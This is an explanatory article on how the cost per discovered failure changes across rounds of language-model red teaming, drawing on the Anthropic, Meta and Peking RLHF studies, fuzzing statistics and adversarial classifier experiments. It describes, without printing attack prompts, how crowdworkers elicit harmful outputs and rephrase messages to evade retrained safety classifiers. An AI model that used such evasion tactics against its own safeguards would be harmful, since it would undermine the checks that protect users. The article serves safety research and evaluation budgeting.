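# The Rising Cost of Finding Failures Across Rounds of Language Model Red Teaming

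## Red-teaming rounds and the cost of a found failure

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model produce harmful output, to find and fix its failures. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 review by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, traces the term to the US military, which formally used red teaming as early as the 1960s to model the behavior of the Soviet Union. The practice spread to computer security and then to the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In their version, people write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, raters judge the answers, and the developer retrains the model on those judgments. Each such cycle is called a round, and the next round begins with the retrained model.

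A red-teaming round costs money even if it finds no failures. If the retraining works, the model in the second round no longer fails where it did in the first, and attackers may take longer to find each new failure. Whether the search time rises, and how steeply, matters to anyone setting a safety budget. The answer depends on what people do in each round and on defining cost the same way across rounds.

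Of the six red-teaming cases that Feffer and colleagues compared, some had a single round. In others, such as the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, the testers used early results to choose where to look next.

### One round, step by step

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a chat model and try to make it behave badly. The workers produced 38,961 attacks. Their instructions offered little more than a short list of example topics. Meta directed its annotators more closely when it built the Llama 2 chat models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes guidelines that sort harms into illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice such as bad medical or legal counsel.

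The model then usually gives more than one answer. Anthropic's interface showed two answers at every turn, which gave each attacker two chances to catch a failure with one prompt. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University drew three to six answers per prompt and paired every answer with every other, so three answers made three pairs and six made fifteen. Extra answers hardly change the attack time, but they raise the cost of labeling.

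Next, raters label the harm, and the projects do this differently, which affects any later count of failures. Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful of two answers, known as a preference comparison, and rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. A preference comparison always produces a more harmful answer, even when both are innocuous, so it cannot by itself establish that anything went wrong. The Peking team's raters first marked each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Meta also recorded whether each answer was safe. In the safety data it kept, both answers were safe in 47% of pairs, both unsafe in 35%, and only the rejected one unsafe in 18%. Meta had to have the safe pairs labeled too, although they contained no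 violating response, meaning an answer that breaks the developer's written safety guidelines.

Raters' labels also need checking. In the Peking project, the labeling firm reviewed each batch, and researchers then re-examined at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They chose that threshold partly because perfect agreement would have cost too much.

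The labels then train a second model whose only job is to score harm. Dai and colleagues call theirs a cost model. ("Cost" here means harm, not dollars.) It assigns each answer *y* to a prompt a number *C(y)*, positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. For a pair in which raters found *w* more harmful than *l*, training minimizes

−log σ(*C(w)* − *C(l)*) − log σ(*s_w* · *C(w)*) − log σ(*s_l* · *C(l)*)

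where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *s* is +1 for an answer that raters marked harmful and −1 for one they marked harmless. The first term teaches the ranking. The other two fix the zero point, so that the sign of the score tells safe from unsafe. Meta's equivalent, a safety reward model, runs the other way, with higher scores for safer answers. When Meta added a comparable safe-or-unsafe term to its training, the share of unsafe answers that the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. The yes-or-no harm label seems to earn its price.

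The last step is retraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chat model generates answers, the scoring models grade them, and training shifts the chat model toward answers that score well. The Peking version raises helpfulness while limiting average harm, using a penalty weight that grows automatically when harm rises. Meta at first sampled many answers per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one.

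The Peking team ran this loop three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of harmful answers on the team's evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. By the second round the model already handled most of the team's existing safety prompts, so the researchers began attacking it themselves to find new ones, as one would expect if failures were getting scarcer. But the 2.45% measures how often a fixed set of prompts produces harmful answers, not how many hours a person needs to find a prompt that still works.

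Software can replace the attacker in the same cycle. *MTSA* (2025) describes a system that updates an attacking model and a target model in turn, because new vulnerabilities may appear after each update.

### Why old labels lose value

Labels from one round become less useful in the next because they describe particular answers, and retraining changes the answers. After one round, the cost model has to grade text unlike anything in its training data, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. Touvron and colleagues report that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" in this situation, so Meta gathered fresh comparisons using the latest versions of the chat model before each new tuning iteration. These arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, counting both helpfulness and safety.

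Buying more labels on the old model's answers does not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that no real scoring model can match human judgment everywhere, so even one fitted to unlimited labels on the first chat model's answers is less accurate on answers unlike them. The scoring model therefore becomes less accurate as the chat model moves away from its starting point. Optimization makes this worse, because training rewards whatever the scoring model overrates. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points to evidence that scoring models are poorly calibrated on the answers they score highly, which are the answers training pushes the chat model toward.

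Old labels still have some value. The paper on iterated RLHF describes using only the newest comparisons, combining those from all rounds, or sampling from them. Meta mixed other organizations' public comparisons with its own and saw no harm. The third version of its chat model, trained only on answers sampled from the second, got worse at some tasks, including rhyming, so Meta brought back the best answers from all earlier versions. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts an old reward model to the chat model's current answers after each pass of training and reports faster improvement, though on a narrow test of whether the model complies or refuses when it should. If such methods hold up, developers could replace fewer labels each round. With the methods Meta and Peking used, labeling is a recurring expense that should be counted in the cost of every round.

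### Putting a price on a failure

The cost per discovered failure is all spending on attacking and labeling in a round, divided by the confirmed failures the round produced:

cost per discovered failure = (attack hours × wage + labels × price per label + expert review) ÷ confirmed failures

In a hypothetical round, ten workers each attack a model for two hours at $25 an hour, which costs $500. Raters supply 200 labels at $1 each, adding $200, and nothing is spent on expert review. The round costs $700, so if it yields 14 confirmed failures, each costs $50.

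"Confirmed" means someone has checked the answer against the written guidelines. This check can change both the total cost and the number of failures. In the same invented example, if an expert spends two hours checking the 14 finds at $100 an hour and rejects two, the total becomes $900 for 12 failures, or $75 each, even though neither the model nor the attackers have changed.

The 14 confirmed failures in the original $700 round may not all be different, because people tend to repeat an attack that works. Feffer and colleagues note that attackers on a time limit kept returning to the same risk area because it was easy to get harmful answers there. If four of the 14 failures are near-copies of others, the round produced 10 distinct failures at $70 each. That figure is more useful than $50 to a developer who wants to know what is still broken. The $50 figure, which counts repeats, is also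 valid because repeats have some use as training data, but a series that switches between the two measures will show a false jump in cost.

Average cost also hides the cost of finding the next failure. The invented round lasts two hours, each costing $350 including half the labels. The first hour might produce 10 confirmed failures, eight of them distinct, and the second only four, two of them distinct.

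| Invented example | Spending | Confirmed failures | Cost of each | Distinct failures | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | $350 | 10 | $35.00 | 8 | $43.75 |
| Second hour | $350 | 4 | $87.50 | 2 | $175.00 |
| Whole round | $700 | 14 | $50.00 | 10 | $70.00 |

The $50 and $70 figures are averages. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of each additional failure found in the last stretch of work, is $87.50, or $175 if only new failures count. The marginal figures are a better guide to whether to pay for a third hour, because the averages include the cheap failures already found in the first. Likewise, a program's average cost per failure since it began can stay low long after the latest round has become expensive.

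All of these figures are uncertain because the counts are small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons, and it concentrates on rare events, which failures become if training succeeds. In the invented round, if finds arrive independently and at a steady rate, a count of 14 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run average of about 8 to 23 per round, and so with a true cost of roughly $30 to $91 per failure. Real counts probably vary more than this assumes, because they depend on who is attacking. If a round has no finds, the cost per failure is censored, meaning we know only that it is more than the amount spent.

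The formula also leaves out the computing bill for retraining, the time spent writing guidelines, and recruitment. Recruitment can take considerable effort, as the Peking team's labeling firm tested about 200 candidates and kept 70. These expenses don't depend much on how many failures turn up, so leaving them out makes rounds easier to compare but understates what a program costs. Meta's measure, violations per person-hour (γ), is narrower still, since it counts only successful prompts per red-teamer per hour.

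### What else changes between rounds

It is tempting to read a rise from $50 to $70 as proof that the model got safer. It might be. But other things move between rounds, and any of them can push the figure up or down:

- The testers. Meta took on more annotators as the weeks passed, and they got faster with practice, which lowers cost even against a tougher model. Individuals matter a great deal as well. About 50 of Anthropic's roughly 300 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so losing a handful of them could change a round's yield.
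- Wages and label prices. Double the wage in the invented round and each confirmed failure costs $86 instead of $50.
- The harm policy. Meta kept revising its guidelines to include newly identified risks. A broader policy turns answers that used to pass into violations, and failures get cheaper overnight.
- The scope. The Peking team changed its mix of prompts at the start of every round. Opening a risk area that nobody has tested should bring easy finds; sending people back over old ground should do the reverse.
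- The severity bar. In its human evaluations Meta rated answers from 1 to 5 and counted both 1 (severe) and 2 (mild or moderate) as violations. If only five of the 14 invented failures were severe, a team that counted nothing else would report $140 each.
- The labeling itself. When the Peking team asked raters for one overall judgment in place of separate ones for harm and helpfulness, agreement among them fell to 61.65%, from 66.53% on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness. Agreement with the researchers dropped from at least 90% to below 80%, under the team's own threshold for accepting a batch.

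Labeling can get harder even when the procedure stays the same. As Llama 2 improved, Meta's annotators more often found the two answers nearly equal and marked their choice as negligibly better or unsure. On safety pairs marked this way, the finished safety reward model agreed with the human choice 55.3% of the time, not far above chance, compared with 94.3% where raters saw a clear difference. Meta had also asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and work up to complex ones, so some of the difficulty was intentional. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general treatment of the field, notes that fatigue and the design of the rating interface also affect human judgments.

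Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same criticism of attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. They argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or on measurements of low validity. Cost per failure is calculated by dividing by the number of successful attacks, so it has the same problem, and it also depends on wages and prices.

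Feffer and colleagues propose that every exercise document which version of the model people attacked, who they were, what counted as success, and how much time, computing, money and expertise it took. A stronger remedy is to have the same people attack several models under the same rules. Anthropic did a version of this in 2022, when it randomly assigned workers to models without telling them which one they had.

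## Theory: why the next failure costs more

Even if a developer kept the same testers, wages, guidelines and raters between rounds, the cost per discovered failure would probably rise. Testers find the common failures early and retraining removes them, which leaves rarer ones. A simple probability model that ecologists use when counting species gives a rough idea of how steep the rise should be.

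### The depletion model

Call one prompt, the chat model's answer and the rating of that answer an attempt. Assume the chat model has a fixed list of distinct failures, that an attempt hits at most one of them, and that it hits failure *i* with probability *p_i*. For attempt *n*+1 to be the first to find failure *i*, two things must happen. It must hit *i*, which has probability *p_i*, and all *n* earlier attempts must have missed it, which has probability (1 − *p_i*)^n. Multiplying the two and adding over the whole list gives

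chance that attempt n+1 finds something new = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

The average cost of finding the next distinct failure is the cost of one attempt divided by that chance. Every term in the sum shrinks as *n* grows, and the terms for common failures shrink fastest.

Suppose a chat model has 10 common failures that each occur once in 100 attempts, 100 uncommon ones that each occur once in 10,000, and 1,000 rare ones that each occur once in a million. A tester starts with an 11.1% chance of finding a failure on each attempt, of which the common failures contribute 10 percentage points, the uncommon ones 1 and the rare ones 0.1. Finding a failure therefore takes about 9 attempts on average. After retraining removes the common failures, the chance falls to 1.1% and finding a failure takes about 91 attempts. Once the uncommon failures are also removed, it takes 1,000. At $2 an attempt, the average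 cost of finding a failure rises from $18 to $182 to $2,000.

The first retraining in this example fixes only 10 of the 1,110 distinct failures, but it stops 90% of the harmful answers. So the share of harmful answers could fall as sharply as it did for the Peking team while nearly all of the failures remained.

Cost also rises within a round, before any retraining. If nobody fixes anything in the invented chat model, the averages look like this:

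| Attempts so far | Distinct failures found | Attempts for the next new failure | Attempts per failure, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 99 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 214 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 205 | 1,105 | 9 |

The last column never changes because the common failures are still there and testers keep hitting them. A team that counts repeats will therefore see a flat cost during a round and a jump after retraining, while one that counts only distinct failures will see its cost rise throughout.

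The tenfold steps between rounds, from 9 to 91 to 1,000, come from the numbers in the example. At each step the failures get 100 times rarer but 10 times more numerous, so their combined chance falls by a factor of 10. Other mixtures give very different results:

| Number of common, uncommon and rare failures | Attempts per find at first | After fixing the common ones | After fixing the uncommon ones too |
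|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10 | 10 | 990 | 100,000 |
| 10, 100 and 1,000 | 9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 10, 1,000 and 100,000 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The depletion model predicts that retraining makes the next failure harder to find, but how much harder depends on how many rare failures the chat model has. If it has enough of them, the next one is hardly any harder to find.

### How bugs are spread in software

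Software engineers have data on the same question for bugs. They look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analyzed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs, using two popular tools, LibFuzzer and AFL. The programs included 263 from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which got four six-hour runs each, and 25 with at least one known vulnerability, which got 20 runs each.

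Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to make 166 fuzzing campaigns crash fell from almost six hours to under a minute. But each additional vulnerability found in the same time took exponentially more machines, so every doubling added about the same number of vulnerabilities. A straight line fitted to the number of additional vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation.

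Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with the depletion model, assuming that bugs are about equally numerous at every level of rarity. Each doubling of effort then uncovers a rarer batch of bugs, about the same size as the one before. Their simulations with 1,000 bugs spread in this way produced the same straight line. The pattern does not hold if all bugs are equally likely or if there is only one bug.

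That spread matches the 10, 10 and 10 row of the table, the steepest of the three. If a red team gains *k* new failures every time it doubles its attempts, then after *n* attempts the next failure takes about 0.7 × *n* ÷ *k* more, so the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number already made. With five new failures per doubling and 10,000 attempts already made, the next failure takes about 1,400 more attempts.

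Even after the known bugs are fixed, finding new ones takes far more machines. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google used that month, would then find at most five more.

The result may not carry straight over to chat models. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the time stamps of existing runs by the number of machines. This assumes perfect coordination, so their costs are too low if anything. Some programs also departed from the law. In LibXML2, a library for reading structured documents, code coverage jumped unexpectedly late in the search.

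The fuzzing data also come from programs that nobody repaired during the experiment. Current studies leave bugs in place, while earlier researchers fixed them, according to a 2023 post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Fuzzers therefore hit the same bugs repeatedly. In one dataset, eight fuzzers found 77 distinct bugs in the program JasPer over more than 15,000 runs. A red-teaming round ends with a repair that changes the whole chat model, whereas a programmer usually patches a few lines.

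The biggest difference may be that the testers can think. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their result, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that better tools can cut the cost by orders of magnitude. A skilled red-teamer can have a similar effect by changing tactics.

### Estimating what is left from failures seen once

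A red team doesn't know how many rare failures its chat model has, but it can estimate the chance of a new find from its own records. Naturalists had the same problem. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. During the Second World War Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new while they were breaking German Enigma codes. It needs only two counts:

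chance that the next attempt finds something new ≈ failures seen exactly once ÷ attempts made

This Good–Turing estimate follows almost directly from the depletion model. In *n* attempts, the expected number of failures seen exactly once is Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing by *n* gives the depletion formula with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, a negligible difference when *n* is large. After 1,000 attempts on the unrepaired chat model in the example, testers would have seen about 10 failures exactly once. The estimate is then 10/1,000, or 1%, which means about 100 attempts per new failure, close to the 99 in the first table.

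*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to software testing, using a week of fuzzing the image library libjpeg-turbo. The fuzzer found no crashes, so Böhme counted distinct paths through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, which gives each new input about a 7 in a million chance of taking a new path, or a new path roughly every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had taken 95 paths exactly once, and the expected wait for a new path was 15 minutes.

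Böhme compared this with a more obvious measure, the time since the last find, and found the latter nearly useless. At 12 hours the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without a new path, although it was still finding new paths quickly on average. At 24 hours the search was almost exhausted, yet the fuzzer had found a new path 31 seconds earlier. A red team lead who stops a round after an unproductive afternoon, or extends it because someone just found something, is relying on the same measure.

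Estimates of the number of failures left are less reliable. Böhme used the counts of paths seen once and twice to estimate what share of all paths the fuzzer had found. His figures after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,400 paths, and those after 24 hours imply about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the 24-hour estimate of the total.

To use Good–Turing, a red team has to log every attempt, including those that drew a harmless answer, because the estimate divides by the number of attempts. It also needs a consistent rule for near-copies. If raters count every new wording as a distinct failure, almost every failure will appear only once and the estimate will be far too high, while lumping different failures together will make it too low.

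### Rounds that find nothing

In the invented example, 300 attempts per round yield an average of about 33 failures in the first round, three in the second and 0.3 in the third. The third round would therefore yield no failures three times out of four, leaving a censored result.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the chance of a find after a round with no finds. If the chance of a find is *p* per attempt, the probability of no finds in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 attempts without a find, the team can say with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%. The chance could still be far lower, and in the example it is 1 in 1,000.

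Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no trial patient had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that because 3/*n* is an upper limit, it can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. For medical studies that report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule accounts only for the number of attempts, so 300 crude prompts without a failure give the same 1% limit as 300 ingenious ones, but the limit from the crude prompts applies only to prompts of that kind.

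The same arithmetic applies to cost. If 300 attempts at $2 each find no failures, the first failure would cost more than $600. But the testers may have been unlucky, so the long-run average could be lower. If the chance of finding a failure is below 1% per attempt, each failure takes at least 100 attempts on average, or $200. So after a round that finds nothing, we can say with 95% confidence that the average cost of a failure is at least a third of what the round cost.

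Leaving rounds with no finds out of the records makes failures look cheaper to find than they are. Suppose ten teams each spend $600 at the stage where finding a failure takes 1,000 attempts on average. Together they spend $6,000 and find about three failures, or $2,000 per failure. If the developer counts only the teams that found something, the average is a little over $500.

Showing that a failure is very rare costs much more than finding common ones. By the rule of three, testers need about 3 million attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1 in a million per attempt. At $2 an attempt, that costs $6 million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes another upper limit, based on Good–Turing, for tests that have found no error. Testers sort every behavior they see, harmless or not, into kinds. Any error must belong to a kind they haven't seen,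 so the chance of seeing a new kind is an upper limit on the chance of an error. After 24 hours without a crash in Böhme's case, this limit was about 8 in 10 million per input, looser than the rule of three's limit of about 1 in 42 million.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A round that finds no failures provides more information than the rule of three uses. A chat model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt it refused once might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each prompt, calling it the elicitation probability, and used it to predict failures at a much larger scale than they had tested.

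The method starts with a sample of, say, 1,000 prompts and an elicitation probability *p* for each. Jones and colleagues convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the tiny values. For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the sample, such as the worst in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

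To test this, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases.

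They also forecast how often a prompt would exceed a set elicitation probability, using only samples that contained no such prompt. The inverse of that frequency is the number of attempts per find. Single forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, so a prediction of 1,000 attempts could easily mean 150 or 6,500. Such crude forecasts would still give a developer an estimate before the first find, whereas the rule of three gives only a limit.

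Jones and colleagues simplified the frequency forecasts by using the probability of a telltale word, which they could read directly from the chat model, as a stand-in for harmful content. When they instead sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they needed at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. The forecasts then correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would fail on more than half its tries.

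They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a computing budget on a cheap model or an expensive one to write the attacks. Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The gain seems modest when the options are close.

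Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, with attackers who did not adapt and test prompts drawn from the same source as the later ones. A new red-teaming round changes the chat model and usually the prompts. A developer can use a forecast from round one to estimate what a longer round one would have found, but it is of little use for predicting round two.

### What would break the prediction

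The depletion model assumes that testers stay equally skilled, that the list of failures is fixed, and that retraining removes exactly the failures testers found. None of these assumptions is reliable. The effects below come from reasoning with invented numbers, and they all start from the example after its first retraining, when finding a failure takes 91 attempts.

Testers get better with practice, and if that doubles their chance of hitting each remaining failure, a find takes about 45 attempts. AFL, the fuzzer Böhme used, learns in a limited way, because it keeps inputs that reached new parts of the program and builds on them. Ten minutes into one run, it had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. A red-teamer who finds a new approach and shares it with colleagues could cause a similar jump. A blind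 comparison like Anthropic's, with the old version mixed in with the new one, would show whether the same testers now find failures in the old version faster than they used to, which would mean they have improved.

Retraining can also cause new failures. Training a chat model to refuse one kind of request could change how it handles others. If retraining adds nine failures that each turn up once in 1,000 attempts, a find takes 50 attempts on average. Testers could try each new find several times on the previous version, since answers vary. If the old version also fails, the failure existed before retraining. If only the new version fails, retraining probably caused it.

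New abilities add failures to the list, as opening an untested risk area does. If image input or a new language adds ten more failures that each turn up in 1 in 100 attempts, finding the next failure again takes 9 attempts. In this case, the developer only has to report results for the old and new areas separately.

Fixes may generalize, so that training on one harmful answer also stops related ones that nobody has found. If fixing the common failures also removed half of the uncommon ones, finding a failure would take 167 attempts. Costs would then rise faster than the depletion model predicts, which would be good news because fewer failures would remain. A narrow fix might instead block only the wording in the training data, so that testers could rephrase the prompt and the cost would barely change. To tell which has happened, a developer can test the retrained version on confirmed failures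 that were kept out of the training data and on reworded copies of the failures that were included.

These effects can offset one another. If testers become twice as good while the chat model becomes twice as hard to break, the cost per failure stays flat, as it would if neither had changed. To separate the effects, testers need a log of every attempt, with the details that Feffer and colleagues ask for about a whole exercise and a note of any earlier failure the attempt repeats. They also need working copies of the old versions. Keeping the log takes little effort, but testing old versions takes time away from looking for failures in the new one.

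## Experiments that time people across rounds

Between 2019 and 2022, five research teams ran the kind of experiment that the depletion model describes. They paid people to attack a model, retrained it on what those people wrote, and had people attack it again. All five teams tested classifiers, which sort text into categories such as offensive or harmless and don't hold conversations. A failure in these experiments is a text the classifier puts in the wrong category.

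Most of the teams reported the share of attempts that worked, and a share of 25% means an average of four attempts per success. These figures include repeats of the same model failure.

### How often attacks got through

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) at Facebook started with a classifier trained to recognize offensive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers themselves considered offensive but that the classifier would mark as safe. Workers could earn up to five points per session and had two tries for each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained the classifier and started again, three times in all. From the second round, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

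Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, did something similar for hate speech over four rounds of about 10,000 entries each. They trained 20 annotators, paid them £16 an hour and had them write both hateful entries the classifier might miss and harmless ones it might wrongly flag.

| Round | Offensive messages that got through (Dinan) | Attempts per success | Hate speech entries that fooled the classifier (Vidgen) | Attempts per success |
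|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 1.3 | 54.7% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 3.2 | 34.3% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 18.3% | 5.5 | 27.8% | 3.6 |
| 4 | – | – | 27.7% | 3.6 |

The effort per success roughly quadrupled for the offensive messages and doubled for the hate speech. Both increases are much less steep than the invented 9, 91 and 1,000 attempts in the previous section. The closest match there is the mixture with 100,000 rare failures, where the number of attempts went from 3 to 5 to 10. The match is weak evidence that these classifiers had that many rare failures, because the depletion model assumes that testers keep drawing from the same pool of attacks, and these testers changed what they wrote. Between Dinan's first and third rounds, the share of successful messages containing profanity fell from 2.6% to 1.2%, while the share containing the word "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8%.

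The hate speech series stops rising after round 3, probably because the classifier had almost stopped improving. When Vidgen's team built the classifier for round 3, they repeated the round 2 data 100 times in the training data. For round 4 they added the round 3 data only once, so it had very little weight. The team later tested every classifier on the round 4 entries. On a score where 100 is perfect and hateful and harmless entries count equally, the classifier from round 2 scored 60.9, the one from round 3 scored 74.8 and the one from round 4 scored 76.0. A flat series can therefore mean that the latest retraining did little, even when there are still failures to find.

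The first drop, from 54.7% to 34.3%, is also hard to interpret because it reflects a change in the kind of attack as well as a better classifier. Half of the entries from round 2 on, but none in round 1, were lightly edited copies of other entries with the opposite label. Annotators wrote these copies without seeing how the classifier responded.

Checking entries also got harder. Vidgen's team found that agreement between annotators fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The later entries included more subtle, implied hate, which people disagree about more. Experts had to review nearly 1,000 entries in each of the last two rounds, up from 760 in round 2, and expert review is usually the most expensive labor in the formula for cost per failure.

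### Tries and seconds

An attempt can take ten seconds or ten minutes, so attempts per success are only part of the cost. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) recorded both attempts and time. It used natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Crowdworkers received a passage and one of the three answers, and wrote a statement that fit the answer but led the model to choose another. Other workers then checked the writer's answer, and the find counted as confirmed only if they judged that answer right.

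| Round | Statements the model got wrong | Confirmed by checkers | Tries, mean (median) | Seconds per confirmed example, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 (2.0) | 199.2 (125.2) |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 (4.0) | 355.3 (189.1) |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 (4.0) | 284.0 (157.0) |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 (5.0) | 337.3 (189.6) |

From round 1 to round 2, the confirmed error rate more than halved and the average time rose by 78%. In round 3, the error rate rose slightly and the average time fell by a fifth, to 284 seconds. Nie and colleagues had used only Wikipedia passages until then, and for round 3 they added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts and how-to articles. The new sources made errors easier to find, much as a red team would find failures more easily in an untested risk area.

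The Wikipedia passages in round 3 allow a fairer comparison with round 2. On these, the error rate fell again and the number of tries rose by 16%, but the average time dropped by 5% and the median hardly moved. Attacking the model on Wikipedia passages therefore became harder in round 3 when measured by number of tries but not by time. Nie and colleagues write that the average time went up with later rounds, which is true only from the first round to the second. Writers seem to have worked faster, since dividing seconds by tries gives about 59 seconds per try in round 1, 56 in round 2 and 46 on the Wikipedia passages in round 3. Practice could explain this, and so could higher pay, because the team raised its payments as the rounds got harder. The time figures leave out that added cost.

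Checkers also rejected more of the finds after round 1. They confirmed about 62% of the statements that the model got wrong in round 1 and 49% in each of the next two rounds. A red team that pays for every apparent find would therefore pay more per confirmed failure even if the attackers' hit rate stayed the same.

The increase from round 1 to round 2 is less impressive than it looks, partly because the limit on tries also changed. In round 1, writers could give up on a passage after five failed tries, but in later rounds they had to continue for up to ten. A higher limit keeps people working on the hardest passages, which raises the average number of tries and time spent even if the model is identical.

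Nie's team also switched models after round 1, from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger model, which they trained on the round 1 data and one additional public dataset. They later tested RoBERTa on 1,000 statements that had fooled BERT. Without training on round 1 data, RoBERTa answered 54.0% of them correctly, against 33% for guessing. Adding that data raised its score to 68.7%. So a better model could handle much of what had fooled BERT without having seen the attacks. A developer who upgrades the underlying model between red-teaming rounds will find it equally hard to say how much of the extra effort needed to find failures came from the safety training.

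### Better attackers or a better classifier

If attackers improve while the model does, the figures above understate how much harder it has become to make the model fail. Vidgen and colleagues say this applies to their own results, since their annotators became more skilled over four months of work. The team did not measure this effect, but two of the other teams kept a model unchanged for comparison.

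Dinan's experiment used the original classifier as a fixed standard and scored every message in every round with it. This classifier missed 74.3% of the messages in round 1, 75.8% in round 2 and 83.2% in round 3. So the crowdworkers were getting slightly better at fooling the old classifier while failing more and more often against the new one. The comparison isn't perfect, because workers in later rounds had to get past both classifiers, which gave them a reason to write subtler messages. Still, it rules out tiredness or carelessness among the workers as the reason the success rate fell.

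Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a 20-round experiment with comparison groups. They used a simpler version of Nie's task, with two possible answers, on ten passages from old books. Three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 statements per round. One group attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round, the second attacked the starting model throughout, and the third wrote statements without a model to attack. Nobody could join more than one group, and all three groups worked at the same time of day.

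The share of statements that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly constant for 20 rounds, apart from ups and downs as workers came and went. The share that fooled the retrained model fell. Both groups had the same task and the same amount of practice, so practice can't explain the difference, and the retraining must have made the model harder to fool.

The flat line for the fixed model also suggests that these crowdworkers didn't improve much. A professional red team might improve more. Each group had more than 100 workers, few of whom could have written enough statements to become expert. Vidgen's 20 annotators, by contrast, worked for months and discussed their tactics in meetings.

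### Minutes per failure at Redwood Research

The best-controlled timing experiment comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model add one sentence to short extracts from amateur fiction and used a classifier to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. They chose injuries because people can recognize them without special training. A failure was an injurious continuation that the classifier let through.

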